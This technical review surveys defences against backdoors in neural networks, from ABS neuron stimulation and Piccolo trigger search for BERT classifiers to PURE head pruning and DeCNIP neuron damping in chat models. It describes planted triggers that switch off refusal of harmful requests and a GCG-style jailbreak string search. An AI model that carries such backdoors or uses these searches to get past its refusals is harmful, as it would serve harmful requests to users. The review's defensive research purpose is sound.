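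Suppose an early neuron adds 6 units of some direction, other neurons add 4, and later depletion neurons remove half of the total. Normally 5 units reach the output. If a tester switches off the early neuron, 2 units reach it, so the output changes by only 3 although the neuron was adding 6. The effect of stimulation shrinks in the same way, since 10 extra units would arrive as 5. If the depletion neurons respond only above some level and then remove all the excess, the output may not change at all.

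This mechanism is an inference from the weights, since Gerstner and Schütze didn't ablate neurons and measure how later layers reacted. It fits other evidence that transformer layers overlap in what they do. Voita and colleagues cite experiments in which removing or reordering whole layers had little effect on performance.

A defender therefore can't rule out a neuron just because ablating it has little effect. The neuron may be one of several that can carry the backdoor, or later layers may have made up for its loss. A pruning method that tests neurons one at a time and keeps those with little effect could leave the backdoor in place.

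### Sensitivity to weight changes

ANP doesn't need any single neuron to force the output, but it activates a dormant neuron partly by shrinking its negative bias, and Llama's MLP neurons have no bias. Multiplying the gate's weights by anything between 0.6 and 1.4 changes a weighted sum of −5 to between −7 and −3, and even at −3 the gate's output is only −0.14. The gate can open only if changes elsewhere in the network alter the neuron's input. Changing 459,000 neurons at once may well do that, but it would also disturb the model's ordinary abilities.

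Those abilities can be extremely fragile. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that switching off between three and five neurons was enough to ruin several ordinary models. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an earlier model of the same size, switching off five neurons raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 10.9 to about 1.5 million. The study's definition of a neuron is broader than this section's and includes units in the projection at the end of the MLP. Switching a neuron off is also a bigger change than scaling its weights by 40%. Even so, the study shows that the most sensitive neurons in a language model may have nothing to do with a backdoor. ANP's training objective should protect such neurons from pruning, but simply ranking neurons by sensitivity would not.

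Scores that use only the weights, like the channel Lipschitz bound, can be computed without running the model. Zeng and colleagues tested five checks of this type on the last MLP layer, using 35 backdoored and 31 clean models. The worst, based on the combined size of a neuron's weight vectors, flagged 83% of the backdoored models but also 14 of the clean ones. The best single check flagged about three quarters of the backdoored models and three clean ones. Together, the five checks flagged 91% of the backdoored models and three clean ones. All the backdoors in this test came from one method, so these rates may not apply to backdoors from poisoned training data.

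### What a stimulation scan would cost

The size of a language model looks like an obvious obstacle to ABS, which has to stimulate every neuron. The following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose a tester forces each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B to 10 levels on 100 prompts, and looks only at the first token of the answer:

458,752 × 10 × 100 ≈ 459 million runs

If the tester stores the results for the earlier tokens and forces the neuron only at the last position, each run processes one token. That takes about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion in total. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 380 to 430 trillion operations per second on each H100 chip while training the largest model in the family. At 400 trillion, the costs would be:

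| Search | One-token runs | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons, first token | 459 million | 5 hours |
| Single neurons, answers of 200 tokens | 92 billion | 42 days |
| Pairs of neurons, first token | 105 trillion | 133 years |
| Pairs of neurons, answers of 200 tokens | 21 quadrillion | 27,000 years |

The first search could be about twice as fast, because the tester only has to rerun the layers after the forced neuron. It could also be much slower, because a real scan would probably use the chip less efficiently than a well-tuned training run. Either way, it is feasible. The number of neurons isn't the main obstacle, since the largest image models that ABS scanned in 2019 already had millions.

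Checking only the first token could be enough for a refusal backdoor, since the model usually starts to refuse or comply straight away, but it would miss a backdoor that inserts a flaw halfway through a program. To catch that kind, the tester needs to generate complete answers and judge them, which adds to the 42 days in the table. A large laboratory could spread the work over many chips, but a user checking a downloaded model probably couldn't.

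Almost no one has enough computing power to search pairs of neurons. The less compute-intensive of the two pair searches would take about 4% of the compute that Meta budgeted for training its 405-billion-parameter model, and it would still miss a backdoor that depends on three neurons together.

The attribution method that Arora and colleagues used can choose candidates with less computation than forcing neurons one by one, because it estimates every neuron's contribution with a single backward pass per prompt. When there is no second prompt for comparison, it multiplies each neuron's current activation by a gradient. A neuron that is inactive on the clean prompt then gets a score near zero, even if activating it could strongly affect the output. The method would therefore overlook the dormant neurons that ABS was designed to find.

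### No direct test so far

No published study appears to have used a stimulation scan to look for backdoors in a generative language model. One reason, according to Zeng and colleagues, may be that methods such as ABS and Neural Cleanse assume a fixed target class, whereas an agent's harmful action is a sequence of tokens generated one after another. Stimulating a neuron might produce the first token but not the rest.

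The closest experiment had a different purpose. Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, wanted to improve accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They scaled each neuron's weights from zero up to their normal size and added up the effect on the model's highest logit:

score = w × ∫₀¹ (∂M / ∂w at αw) dα

In this formula, w is the neuron's weight, α is the scaling factor and M is the highest logit. They averaged the scores over about ten questions, then pruned the highest-scoring neurons in a single layer, trying different layers and pruning amounts to find what worked best. Accuracy improved on all six benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the model. For the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 44.9% to 49.7%.

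Like ABS, this method measures how one neuron affects the output over a range of values. But the range stops at the neuron's normal activation, so the method can't show what a dormant neuron would do if a trigger activated it. The score also tracks the token the model already ranks highest, whereas ABS would look for a token that shouldn't rank highest.

Ali and colleagues argue that some of the pruned neurons drove confident answers through shortcuts learned from particular datasets. These shortcuts are the language-model counterpart of the deer antlers that ABS found in clean image classifiers. A scan of Llama-3.1-8B would probably find many of them, so the tester would need another way to tell them from a planted backdoor.

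## Text classifiers: reconstructing word triggers and pruning attention heads

When researchers extended these ideas to transformers, they started with text classifiers. A text classifier reads a sentence or a review and picks from a short list of labels, such as "positive" and "negative", so the defender still has a fixed set of target labels to check. Much of this work used BERT, a transformer that reads the whole text at once. BERT adds a special token at the start of the text, and the classifier uses that token's vector in the last layer as a summary of the text when choosing the label.

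*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) reports an early test of pruning dormant neurons in backdoored text models. Light pruning lowered clean accuracy but left the triggers working, and heavier pruning badly damaged both clean accuracy and the triggers' effectiveness.

### Why trigger reconstruction breaks on text

ABS can reconstruct triggers because pixels vary continuously. If making a pixel slightly redder activates the suspect neuron more, gradient descent can make it redder still, and the result is always a valid picture. Text doesn't allow such small steps, because a model gives each token an ID number and uses it to look up the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, in a table. In BERT's table, "way" is number 2,126 and there is nothing between that and number 2,127, so the gradient can't pass back through the table to the token IDs.

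Yingqi Liu, first author of *ABS*, returned to this problem in *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), which describes a scanner for text models. One of its examples is a model from the TrojAI competition whose trigger is the word "immensity".

A defender could try to optimize the trigger's embedding directly. Doing so produced an embedding that changed the label of all 20 test sentences but didn't match any word. The nearest word, "lankan", worked on only 25% of them. BERT has about 30,000 tokens in a space of 768 dimensions, so almost no point in that space corresponds to a token.

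A method called GBDA instead gives each unknown token a set of weights over the whole vocabulary and optimizes those weights. "Immensity" consists of three tokens, "im", "men" and "sity". GBDA adjusted the three positions independently and arrived at "im", "van" and "duty", which don't form a word. No combination of its top candidates had an ASR above 70%.

Another difficulty is that the trigger's length is unknown. With images, the search can start with a large pattern and shrink it gradually, which isn't possible with a phrase. A search that is allowed enough words will find some that change the label even in a clean model.

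### Searching over whole words

Liu presents this scanner alongside ABS in his Purdue dissertation, *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*. The scanner searches for trigger words directly instead of stimulating neurons.

Piccolo represents an unknown word as a list x of 7,000 weights, one for each word in a dictionary of common words. Two matrix multiplications replace the table lookup:

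embeddings = x · W · E

W contains the tokens of each word, up to seven, with padding for shorter words. E contains the embedding of each token. For a known word, x is 1 at that word and 0 elsewhere, so the model behaves as it did before, assuming the padding has no effect. For an unknown word, x can be a mixture of words, and gradients can now propagate to it.

Suppose x is 60% "immensity" and 40% "way". The last three token positions then contain:

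- 60% "im" and 40% padding
- 60% "men" and 40% padding
- 60% "sity" and 40% "way"

Raising the weight of "immensity" raises all three of its parts together, so the search can't drift to "im", "van" and "duty".

Piccolo treats each label as a suspected target. It inserts unknown words into clean sentences and adjusts their weights for 100 rounds to make the model output that label. The weights should add up to 1, but Piccolo enforces this only every 30 rounds, because Liu and colleagues found that enforcing it constantly kept the real trigger words from standing out. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the search produces 20 candidate words. Piccolo tests them singly and in pairs, and reports a backdoor if any word or pair has an ASR above 90%.

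### From words to directions

This test often misses long triggers. One TrojAI model had a trigger of seven unrelated words, and no single word or pair of them activated the backdoor. Three of them together did, but one of the three ranked only 330th in the search. Trying every set of three among the top 330 words would take almost six million tests.

Piccolo therefore also checks whether the model is unusually responsive to a candidate word, even if the word doesn't change the label by itself. This check compares two lists of numbers, θ and I, each as long as the summary vector:

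score = θ · I

Piccolo trains a linear classifier to predict from the summary vector whether a sentence contains the word. The classifier's weights are θ, a direction in activation space that represents the word's presence. Liu and colleagues tested this with 500 random words in an ordinary BERT model, and the classifiers were more than 90% accurate on average.

The list I measures how much each coordinate of the summary vector matters for the suspected label. Piccolo varies one coordinate across its normal range, holds the others fixed, and records how much the gap between the target and original labels' logits changes. It then averages this change over many random summary vectors.

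The two lists should match in a backdoored model because poisoning resembles the linear classifier's training. Both use sentences with and without the word, under different labels. In the model with the seven-word trigger, the candidate "belief" scored 193, while the highest score in a clean comparison model was 119. Piccolo reports a backdoor when a score exceeds 170, a threshold that Liu and colleagues chose by experiment.

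Measuring I resembles ABS's stimulation because both vary one number while holding the rest fixed. But the score sums the contributions of all the coordinates, so no single one has to force the label. Oddly, the score does not reflect whether raising a coordinate helps or hurts the target label, because each entry of I is the size of a range and so is never negative.

### Results on 3,839 models

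Liu and colleagues tested Piccolo on 1,907 clean and 1,932 backdoored models, covering seven architectures and 17 kinds of attack. The defender had at most 20 clean sentences per label. The table shows how often Piccolo and two earlier scanners correctly classified a model as clean or backdoored. T-miner trains a second network to rewrite sentences so that the label changes.

| Models | Piccolo | GBDA | T-miner |
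|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, TrojAI round 5 test set | 87% | 76% | 58% |
| DistilBERT, round 6 test set | 92% | 65% | 53% |
| GPT-2, round 6 test set | 90% | 75% | 51% |
| Small recurrent networks | 94% | 93% | 88% |

All three methods did well on the recurrent networks, but T-miner's accuracy was close to chance on transformers. In the round 6 test set, Piccolo found 213 of the 240 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 18 of the 240 clean ones. Without the direction score it found only 145, so it detected many of these backdoors from a direction without finding a working trigger.

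Piccolo was weakest on long, meaningful triggers. In round 5, it found 96% of the models with a single-character trigger, 83% of those with a word and 68% of those with a phrase. It missed most of the models whose trigger was a specific 31-word sentence. When an attacker chose trigger words outside its 7,000-word dictionary, it found only 53% to 58% of the models. A larger dictionary raised this to between 83% and 87%.

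Piccolo did surprisingly well on triggers that aren't words. In one attack, the trigger is a sentence structure, such as opening with a subordinate clause. Piccolo was at least 90% accurate on models with this backdoor, because the structure makes certain words more common. The phrase "when you" appeared three times in the clean training samples and 120 times in the poisoned ones.

A follow-up, *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (2022), improved the search by gradually forcing the weights towards a single word and backing out of poor solutions. It reports successfully detecting and removing backdoors in a test on more than 1,600 models.

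### PURE: ranking heads by how they spread their attention

Piccolo can detect a backdoor without showing which components carry it. Attention heads are an obvious place to look because only they can move information from the trigger word to the summary token. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) found that the trigger can draw a head's attention away from other words. In one example, a head that normally attended to "brilliant" in a film review attended to the trigger word, "entirely", instead. The study's pruning experiments suggested that this shift in attention was the main cause of the misbehaviour.

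That study identified the heads by using the trigger. Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models via Head Pruning*, looked for a way to find them from clean text alone. Their method, PURE, takes the attention weights a₁ to aₙ that a head gives to the n tokens when it updates the summary token. The weights add up to 1, and their variance shows how concentrated they are:

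variance = Σ (aⱼ − 1/n)² ÷ (n − 1)

With four tokens, the variance is zero when each weight is 0.25, 0.09 when the weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and 0.25 when one token has all the weight.

Zhao and colleagues planted a backdoor in BERT with four rare letter strings as triggers, including "bb". In the last layer, "bb" attracted more than 90% of the attention in five of the 12 heads. In one of those heads, the variance of the attention weights was above 0.0035 on triggered reviews, close to the maximum of 0.0039 for texts of that length, but below 0.0005 on clean ones. The head resembles a dormant neuron because it doesn't focus on any particular token in clean text. Zhao and colleagues cite *Fine-Pruning* as their inspiration.

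PURE then works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the downloaded model on clean data.
2. Compute each head's average variance on clean validation texts.
3. Remove the head with the lowest variance and measure accuracy. Repeat until accuracy falls below 85%.
4. Return to the downloaded model and remove the same heads from it.
5. Fine-tune this pruned model with an added penalty on concentrated attention.

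The penalty in step 5 is the attention normalization. It sums √(a₁² + … + aₙ²) over the remaining heads, with a larger weight in layers where attention is more evenly spread. Each term is smallest when the head attends equally to all tokens. The penalty is meant for heads that pruning misses, including those used for both ordinary language processing and the backdoor. One such head attended mainly to "bad" in a clean review but to "bb" when the trigger was present.

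The table shows the ASR in BERT for three ways of planting the rare-word triggers. RIPPLe adds a training term to make the backdoor more effective, and layer-wise poisoning trains it into every layer so that it survives fine-tuning. The attacker used either the same set of film reviews as the defender or a different one.

| Backdoor | Attacker's data | Fine-tuning only | Pruning only | Normalization only | PURE |
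|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | Different | 83% | 35% | 10% | 10% |
| RIPPLe | Different | 97% | 57% | 11% | 12% |
| Layer-wise | Different | 98% | 21% | 84% | 15% |
| Ordinary poisoning | Same | 100% | 46% | 14% | 15% |
| RIPPLe | Same | 100% | 26% | 11% | 10% |
| Layer-wise | Same | 100% | 98% | 100% | 71% |

PURE lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 points compared with fine-tuning alone. An ASR of 10% is about as low as possible, because a clean model treated with PURE also mislabelled 10% of the triggered reviews.

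Normalization provided most of the defense against the first two attacks, and adding pruning made almost no difference. Pruning helped against the layer-wise backdoor, but the ASR was still 71% with both methods when the attacker had the defender's data. The evidence for removing particular heads is therefore weaker than it appears from PURE's overall figures.

PURE's effect on triggers based on sentence structure or writing style was harder to judge. It lowered the ASR from 42% to 35% for structure and from 35% to 30% for style, but a clean model treated with PURE also had ASRs of 30% and 23%, probably because rewriting a review loses some of its meaning. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) tried six other ways of choosing which heads to prune against the same two triggers. The lowest ASRs were 32% and 28%, while fine-tuning with a higher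 learning rate and no pruning gave 33% and 28%.

### Heads that start to look alike

A trigger spread over a whole sentence has no single word on which heads can concentrate their attention, so it may affect their attention differently. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, recorded how much each head in a backdoored Llama-2 model attended to each prompt token while the model generated its answer. They then computed the cosine similarity between the attention patterns of pairs of heads, which is 1 when the patterns are identical.

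Many heads became nearly identical on triggered inputs. The most similar 1% of pairs of heads had a similarity of at least 0.97 to 0.995, depending on the backdoor, compared with 0.89 to 0.93 on clean inputs. Jin and colleagues suggest that the trigger is such a simple cue for the output that many heads attend only to it.

Similar heads can also be harmless, so they combine similarity with a measure of how strongly the head affects the loss:

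safety = 1 − [α × highest similarity to another head + (1 − α) × relative effect on the loss]

They train, rather than prune, the low-scoring heads to match the average attention pattern of the safe ones. They then fine-tune the model on a few clean samples, using a much lower learning rate for the suspicious heads.

This also worked on generated text. In Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the ASR of backdoors that make the model refuse ordinary requests fell from 89–99% to 9–15%. For backdoors that change the sentiment of an answer, it fell to 17–26%. Jin and colleagues think these are harder to remove because the effect is spread over the whole response.

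The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but the attention heads become alike only when a trigger is present. Jin and colleagues describe a defender who monitors incoming texts and repairs the model when one of them produces this pattern. A defender who has only clean inputs wouldn't see the pattern, so the method can't replace a scan before deployment.

### Ablating single heads in Qwen2.5-7B

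Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, tested attention heads one at a time in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model. Their backdoor makes the model start its answer with "Aha" when the prompt contains "Current year 2024". They ablated each head by making it attend equally to every token up to the current one, so it still passed on information but could no longer favor particular tokens.

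In the layers most important to the backdoor, flattening one attention head lowered the attack success rate by 40% on average. For two backdoors that Lin and colleagues added themselves, the reductions ranged from 38% to 60%.

These are large effects for one head, but they don't show that any particular head is responsible for the backdoor. For the original trigger, the reductions ranged only from 39.8% to 43.2%, so the heads tested all mattered about equally. If each head contributed a separate share of the backdoor, any three would add up to more than 100%. The backdoor may instead depend on the heads in a layer working together. Lin and colleagues don't report how the same ablations affected answers to clean prompts, which would show whether the damage was specific to the backdoor.

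The important layers also change. After Lin and colleagues added their two backdoors, the most important layer for the original backdoor moved from layer 18 to layer 4, and flattening a single head there lowered its ASR by 94% on average. Their defence uses this effect by adding known backdoors so that the unknown one merges with them, then training the model to answer normally when the known triggers appear. The defence reduced the average ASR in Qwen2.5-7B to 4.4% and did not require identifying any head or neuron to remove.

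### Neurons, heads and directions

In these transformers, the clearest marks of a backdoor were attention patterns and word directions, not single MLP neurons. That partly reflects where researchers looked, since most of them measured only heads or the summary vector. Jin and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because they ran neuron pruning and head-based defences on the same classifiers. The table averages their results over five backdoors and two tasks:

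| Defence | What it targets | ASR in BERT | ASR in Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95% | 83% |
| Fine-pruning | Neurons | 30% | 45% |
| PURE | Heads | 26% | 38% |
| Maximum-entropy training | No particular component | 21% | 25% |
| Head alignment | Heads | 16% | 24% |

PURE beat fine-pruning by only four to seven points. Maximum-entropy training, which disrupts the model's learned associations before fine-tuning it normally, did better than both without selecting any components to prune. Head alignment did best, but it could use triggered inputs to identify suspicious heads. A backdoor's activity may therefore be easier to see in heads than in neurons, but the case for pruning heads instead of neurons is modest.

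## DeCNIP: pruning 0.1% of the neurons in generative models

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of removing individual neurons from language models. Its method, DeCNIP, scales down the weights of about 0.1% of a chat model's neurons. Across 20 models with backdoors that make them answer harmful requests they should refuse, DeCNIP lowered the average ASR from 65.2% to 2.9%.

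DeCNIP first searches for a short string that has the same effect as the trigger, then looks for neurons whose activations change when that string is present. The defender needs the model's weights, 50 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones, but in principle doesn't need to know the trigger.

### Searching for a stand-in trigger

Li and colleagues based the search on a pilot study of backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Fragments of a trigger often worked too. In Llama-2, the full trigger "BadMagic" had an ASR of 70%, while "agic" had 52% and "Bad" 34%. In the middle layers, adding the trigger to harmful requests moved their activations away from those of other harmful requests and towards those of harmless ones. The trigger seems to make the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless.

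The search therefore looks for a string m that minimises this loss:

loss(m) = Σ CE(f(m + x), f(y))

Here x is a harmful request, m + x is the same request with the string in front, y is a harmless request, and f gives the model's output probabilities. CE is cross-entropy, which is lower when the two outputs are more alike. The search runs as follows:

1. Start with three exclamation marks as the string.
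2. For each position, use the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, and keep those that really lower the loss.
3. Make a batch of copies, change one random position in each to a token from its shortlist, and keep the best copy.
4. Put the new string in front of the 50 harmful requests. Save it if the model answers enough of them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

This avoids the main difficulty of trigger reconstruction on text, because the search uses the gradient only to choose candidate tokens and always tests real tokens. The technique comes from GCG, a method for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model answer harmful requests even if it has no backdoor.

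The search saved one to three strings per backdoored model. For a Llama-3.1 model with the trigger "Discussing OpenAI", one string was "courthouseinement below". The strings look nothing like the planted triggers but work about as well. For each of the five chat models in the main experiment, the strings' average ASR was within three percentage points of the planted triggers' average.

### Marking neurons and scaling them down

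The second stage measures the average activation of every unit under two conditions. A_trig is the average on harmful requests with the recovered strings. A_normal is the midpoint between the average on harmful requests without a string and the average on harmless requests. DeCNIP marks unit j as over-activated if all four of these hold:

A_normal[j] > 0

A_trig[j] > 0

A_trig[j] − A_normal[j] > η

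(A_trig[j] − A_normal[j]) ÷ A_normal[j] > λ

It marks a unit as sign-flipping if both of these hold:

A_normal[j] × A_trig[j] < 0

|A_trig[j] − A_normal[j]| > η

For Llama-3.1-8B, the thresholds are η = 1.5 and λ = 0.25. With those values, four invented units would come out like this:

| A_normal | A_trig | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | Over-activated |
| 10 | 12 | Not marked, because the rise is only 20% |
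| −1 | 1 | Sign-flipping |
| 4 | 1 | Not marked, because the activation fell |

The last row shows a gap in the method. A trigger could work by suppressing neurons that lead to refusal, and DeCNIP would miss those neurons unless their averages changed sign.

DeCNIP applies these tests to the three weight matrices of each MLP. It looks only for over-activated units in the gate, because the activation function that follows removes most negative values. It looks for both kinds in the up-projection and down-projection. The MLP adds the down-projection's outputs to the residual stream, so some of the "neurons" in the 0.1% appear to be coordinates of the stream rather than MLP neurons.

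DeCNIP then multiplies the weights of the marked units by a damping factor α between 0 and 1. It works through the layers in order and measures each one after altering those before it, so each measurement reflects the earlier changes.

All three matrices contribute. When Li and colleagues left the down-projection unchanged in a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR was 11.1% instead of 0.4%.

### Results on five chat models

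In the main experiment, Li and colleagues planted four backdoors in each of five chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two of the attacks, VPI and SleeperAgent, fine-tune the model on poisoned examples. The other two, BadEdit and JailbreakEdit, write the backdoor directly into the weights. They tested the models on 712 harmful requests that they had not used to build the defence. They counted an answer as a success for the attacker only if one classifier labelled it unsafe and another labelled it as carrying out the request.

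They compared DeCNIP with seven other defences, five of which appear in the table below. "Ordinary pruning" is a general method for making language models smaller. PURE removes attention heads that spread their attention evenly over clean text. The gradient-based head pruning comes from Chapagain and colleagues, and consistency regularization comes from *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024). Safety fine-tuning trains the model further on a public safety dataset.

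The table shows averages over all 20 backdoored models. In MT-Bench, another model grades the tested model's conversations out of 10. HumanEval measures the share of programming problems that the tested model solves on its first attempt.

| Defence | ASR | MT-Bench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 7.6 | 52% |
| Consistency regularization | 44.6% | 7.4 | 50% |
| PURE | 31.8% | 3.8 | 11% |
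| Gradient-based head pruning | 31.1% | 3.8 | 16% |
| Ordinary pruning | 29.9% | 6.0 | 27% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 22.6% | 6.7 | 32% |
| DeCNIP | 2.9% | 7.3 | 51% |

DeCNIP had by far the lowest ASR and kept about 97% of the models' performance, averaged over these two tests and a third on everyday instructions. Its ASR was 2.9% on the recovered strings and 2.5% on the planted triggers, which matter more. The detailed results for individual attacks disagree with the summary for two of the models, so they give an average of 3.4% on the recovered strings instead of 2.9%. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.

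Safety fine-tuning is a stronger rival than its average suggests:

| Model | No defence | Safety fine-tuning | DeCNIP, recovered strings | DeCNIP, planted triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 54.1% | 9.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 52.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 2.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

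Fine-tuning failed on the two Llama models but worked well on the others. On Gemma-2-9B, its ASR was lower than DeCNIP's on the recovered strings, though not on the planted triggers. On Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, it removed most of the backdoor's effect without identifying any neurons and kept more than 90% of the MT-Bench score. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is much less useful because the fine-tuned models could hardly program any more, and their HumanEval score fell from 75% to 0.4%.

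DeCNIP also worked on a much larger model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, where the average ASR over the four attacks fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

The defender can also use the recovered strings to check the repair, a check that fine-pruning doesn't allow. In these experiments, the repaired model's ASR on the recovered strings usually predicted its ASR on the planted trigger fairly well.

### How fair the comparison is

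The three pruning baselines left an ASR of about 30% and damaged the models. None was a natural choice for this task, since ordinary pruning isn't meant to find backdoors and PURE was built for text classifiers, where the backdoor only has to change a label. Li and colleagues ran PURE and gradient-based head pruning largely with their default settings. They didn't run fine-pruning or ANP, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well dormancy or sensitivity would work for choosing which neurons to prune in these models.

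The poor result for consistency regularization is more surprising, because Min and colleagues developed it for generated text. They noticed that in a backdoored model, a trigger disrupts the usually smooth change in the residual stream from one layer to the next. Their defence fine-tunes the model on 100 clean examples with an extra term in the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + c × average of (1 − cos(hₗ, hₗ₋₁))

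Here hₗ is the vector at a token position after layer l, and c sets the strength of the extra term. The term averages over all layers and tokens, and penalises abrupt changes in the vector's direction between layers. The defender has no trigger to cause such changes, so the method shifts the input embeddings slightly in the direction that makes the layers least consistent, then computes the term on the shifted inputs.

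Min and colleagues' own tests used three chat models with backdoors that changed the sentiment of answers or caused refusals. The average ASR fell to between 0.5% and 7%, and each run took less than four minutes.

Another retest also gave mixed results. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found that consistency regularization left an average ASR of 5% in Gemma-3-4B but 63% in Qwen3-4B. It also lowered Gemma's performance on general benchmarks by 15% and raised the share of harmful requests the model answered by 20 percentage points.

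The type of backdoor may explain part of the difference. DeCNIP's test backdoors all turn off refusal, and smoothing the layers doesn't teach a model to refuse. When Min and colleagues applied their method to a clean Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG jailbreaks still worked 29% of the time at the strongest setting, down from 63%. Their method also needs tuning. On one refusal backdoor, raising c by 1 lowered the ASR from about 20% to below 3%, but a defender who didn't know the trigger couldn't have measured that improvement.

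### Full removal ruins the model

The version of DeCNIP behind the main results damps the marked neurons instead of removing them, despite the "pruning" in its name. Li and colleagues list the damping factor as 0.01 in their table of settings but call 0.1 the default elsewhere. The main results match 0.1, so DeCNIP scaled the marked neurons' weights to a tenth of their original values.

The choice matters a great deal, as this test on Llama-3.1-8B with the VPI backdoor shows:

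| Damping factor α | ASR | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full removal) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 4.5% | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 47.9% | 7.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 48.5% | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 15.3% | 48.8% | 7.5 |
| 1 (no change) | 86.5% | 48.9% | 7.9 |

Completely removing the marked units left a model that could barely program or hold a conversation. Unlike the idle neurons that fine-pruning looks for, these units are clearly important for ordinary tasks. Weakening them affects the backdoor more than it affects programming.

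The safe range of α can also be narrow. In Qwen3-8B, α = 0.01 reduced HumanEval from 81% to 1.3%, while α = 0.25 left an ASR of 42%. Of the values tested, only α = 0.1 gave acceptable results on both measures.

DeCNIP marks useful neurons, perhaps in part because of how it defines normal activation. Suppose a neuron averages 4 on harmless requests and 0 on harmful ones, so that A_normal, the midpoint, is 2. If a trigger makes the model treat a harmful request as harmless, the neuron rises to 4 and DeCNIP marks it as over-activated, even though 4 is its average on harmless requests. Li and colleagues define a compromised neuron as one that behaves differently from both normal conditions, but comparing with the midpoint doesn't ensure this. Their pilot study suggests that neurons like the one in this example are common, because it found that triggered requests come to resemble harmless ones.

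The 0.1% figure is weak evidence of how concentrated a backdoor is, because Li and colleagues chose η and λ separately for each model to keep the share of marked neurons within what they considered a reasonable range. They also do not report what happens when a defender scales down the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

### Contrast with a triggered state

Fine-pruning and ANP rely on properties that a defender can measure on clean inputs. DeCNIP instead compares the model's normal state with its state when something has activated the unwanted behaviour. In this respect it is closer to Gu and colleagues' road-sign experiment.

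*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) makes the same distinction for image classifiers. It treats the difference between a neuron's activations on clean and poisoned data as an oracle metric, one that requires information a defender normally lacks. Methods that use only clean data find only a limited share of the neurons where this difference is large. DeCNIP tries to avoid this problem by supplying its own trigger.

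Its success is therefore evidence that a defender who has an input that activates the behaviour can disable these backdoors by pruning a small set of neurons, but not that compromised neurons in a language model stand out on clean text.

If the defender knows the real trigger, removing the backdoor is already fairly easy. Kim and colleagues contrast triggered prompts with ordinary ones to find one direction per layer, then remove it from the weights of the middle and later layers, much as Karayalçin and colleagues did with vision transformers. Over six backdoors per model, the average ASR fell from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma-3-4B and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen3-4B. The edit requires no fine-tuning and doesn't target individual neurons.

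Their experiments also show that such a contrast picks up more than the backdoor. One of the backdoors makes Gemma respond with an insult, which has no obvious connection to refusing harmful requests. Yet the backdoor direction overlapped with directions involved in refusal, and removing it raised the share of harmful requests the model answered by 14 percentage points. When Kim and colleagues protected four refusal directions during the edit, the increase was 5.8 points. The overlap could well be larger in the DeCNIP experiments, because the backdoors there are designed to turn off refusal.

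### Recovered triggers or ordinary jailbreaks

The search in DeCNIP's first stage rewards any string that makes the model treat harmful requests as harmless, including jailbreaks. GCG's jailbreaks often worked even on the clean model that Min and colleagues tested. Hughes and colleagues also found that this kind of search returns jailbreaks rather than planted triggers.

Some evidence connects DeCNIP's strings to the backdoors. Scaling down the neurons that respond to the strings also disabled the planted triggers, so the two must rely on some of the same neurons. The strings' success also varied with the backdoor. In Qwen3-8B, they had an average ASR of 75% to 85% for three of the attacks but only 26% for JailbreakEdit, whose planted trigger was similarly weak. A general jailbreak should work about equally well on all four versions of the model. But the search also accepted weaker strings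 when the planted trigger was weak, which could account for some of this pattern.

Other results fit the jailbreak explanation better. In Gemma-2-9B with the SleeperAgent backdoor, one recovered string had an ASR of 57%, compared with 37% for the planted trigger. A string that worked only by resembling the trigger would be unlikely to have a much higher ASR.

Both sets of results would make sense if planting the backdoor had also weakened refusal in general, so that many strings could overcome it. In the pilot study, the harmful requests used to plant the backdoors all contained the trigger, and Li and colleagues don't mention also training the models to refuse the same requests without it. In the backdoored Llama-2 models from that study, even the least effective trigger fragment had an ASR of 30%. Li and colleagues don't report how often any of their models answered harmful requests with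 no trigger, so it is unclear how much of the ASR depended on having one.

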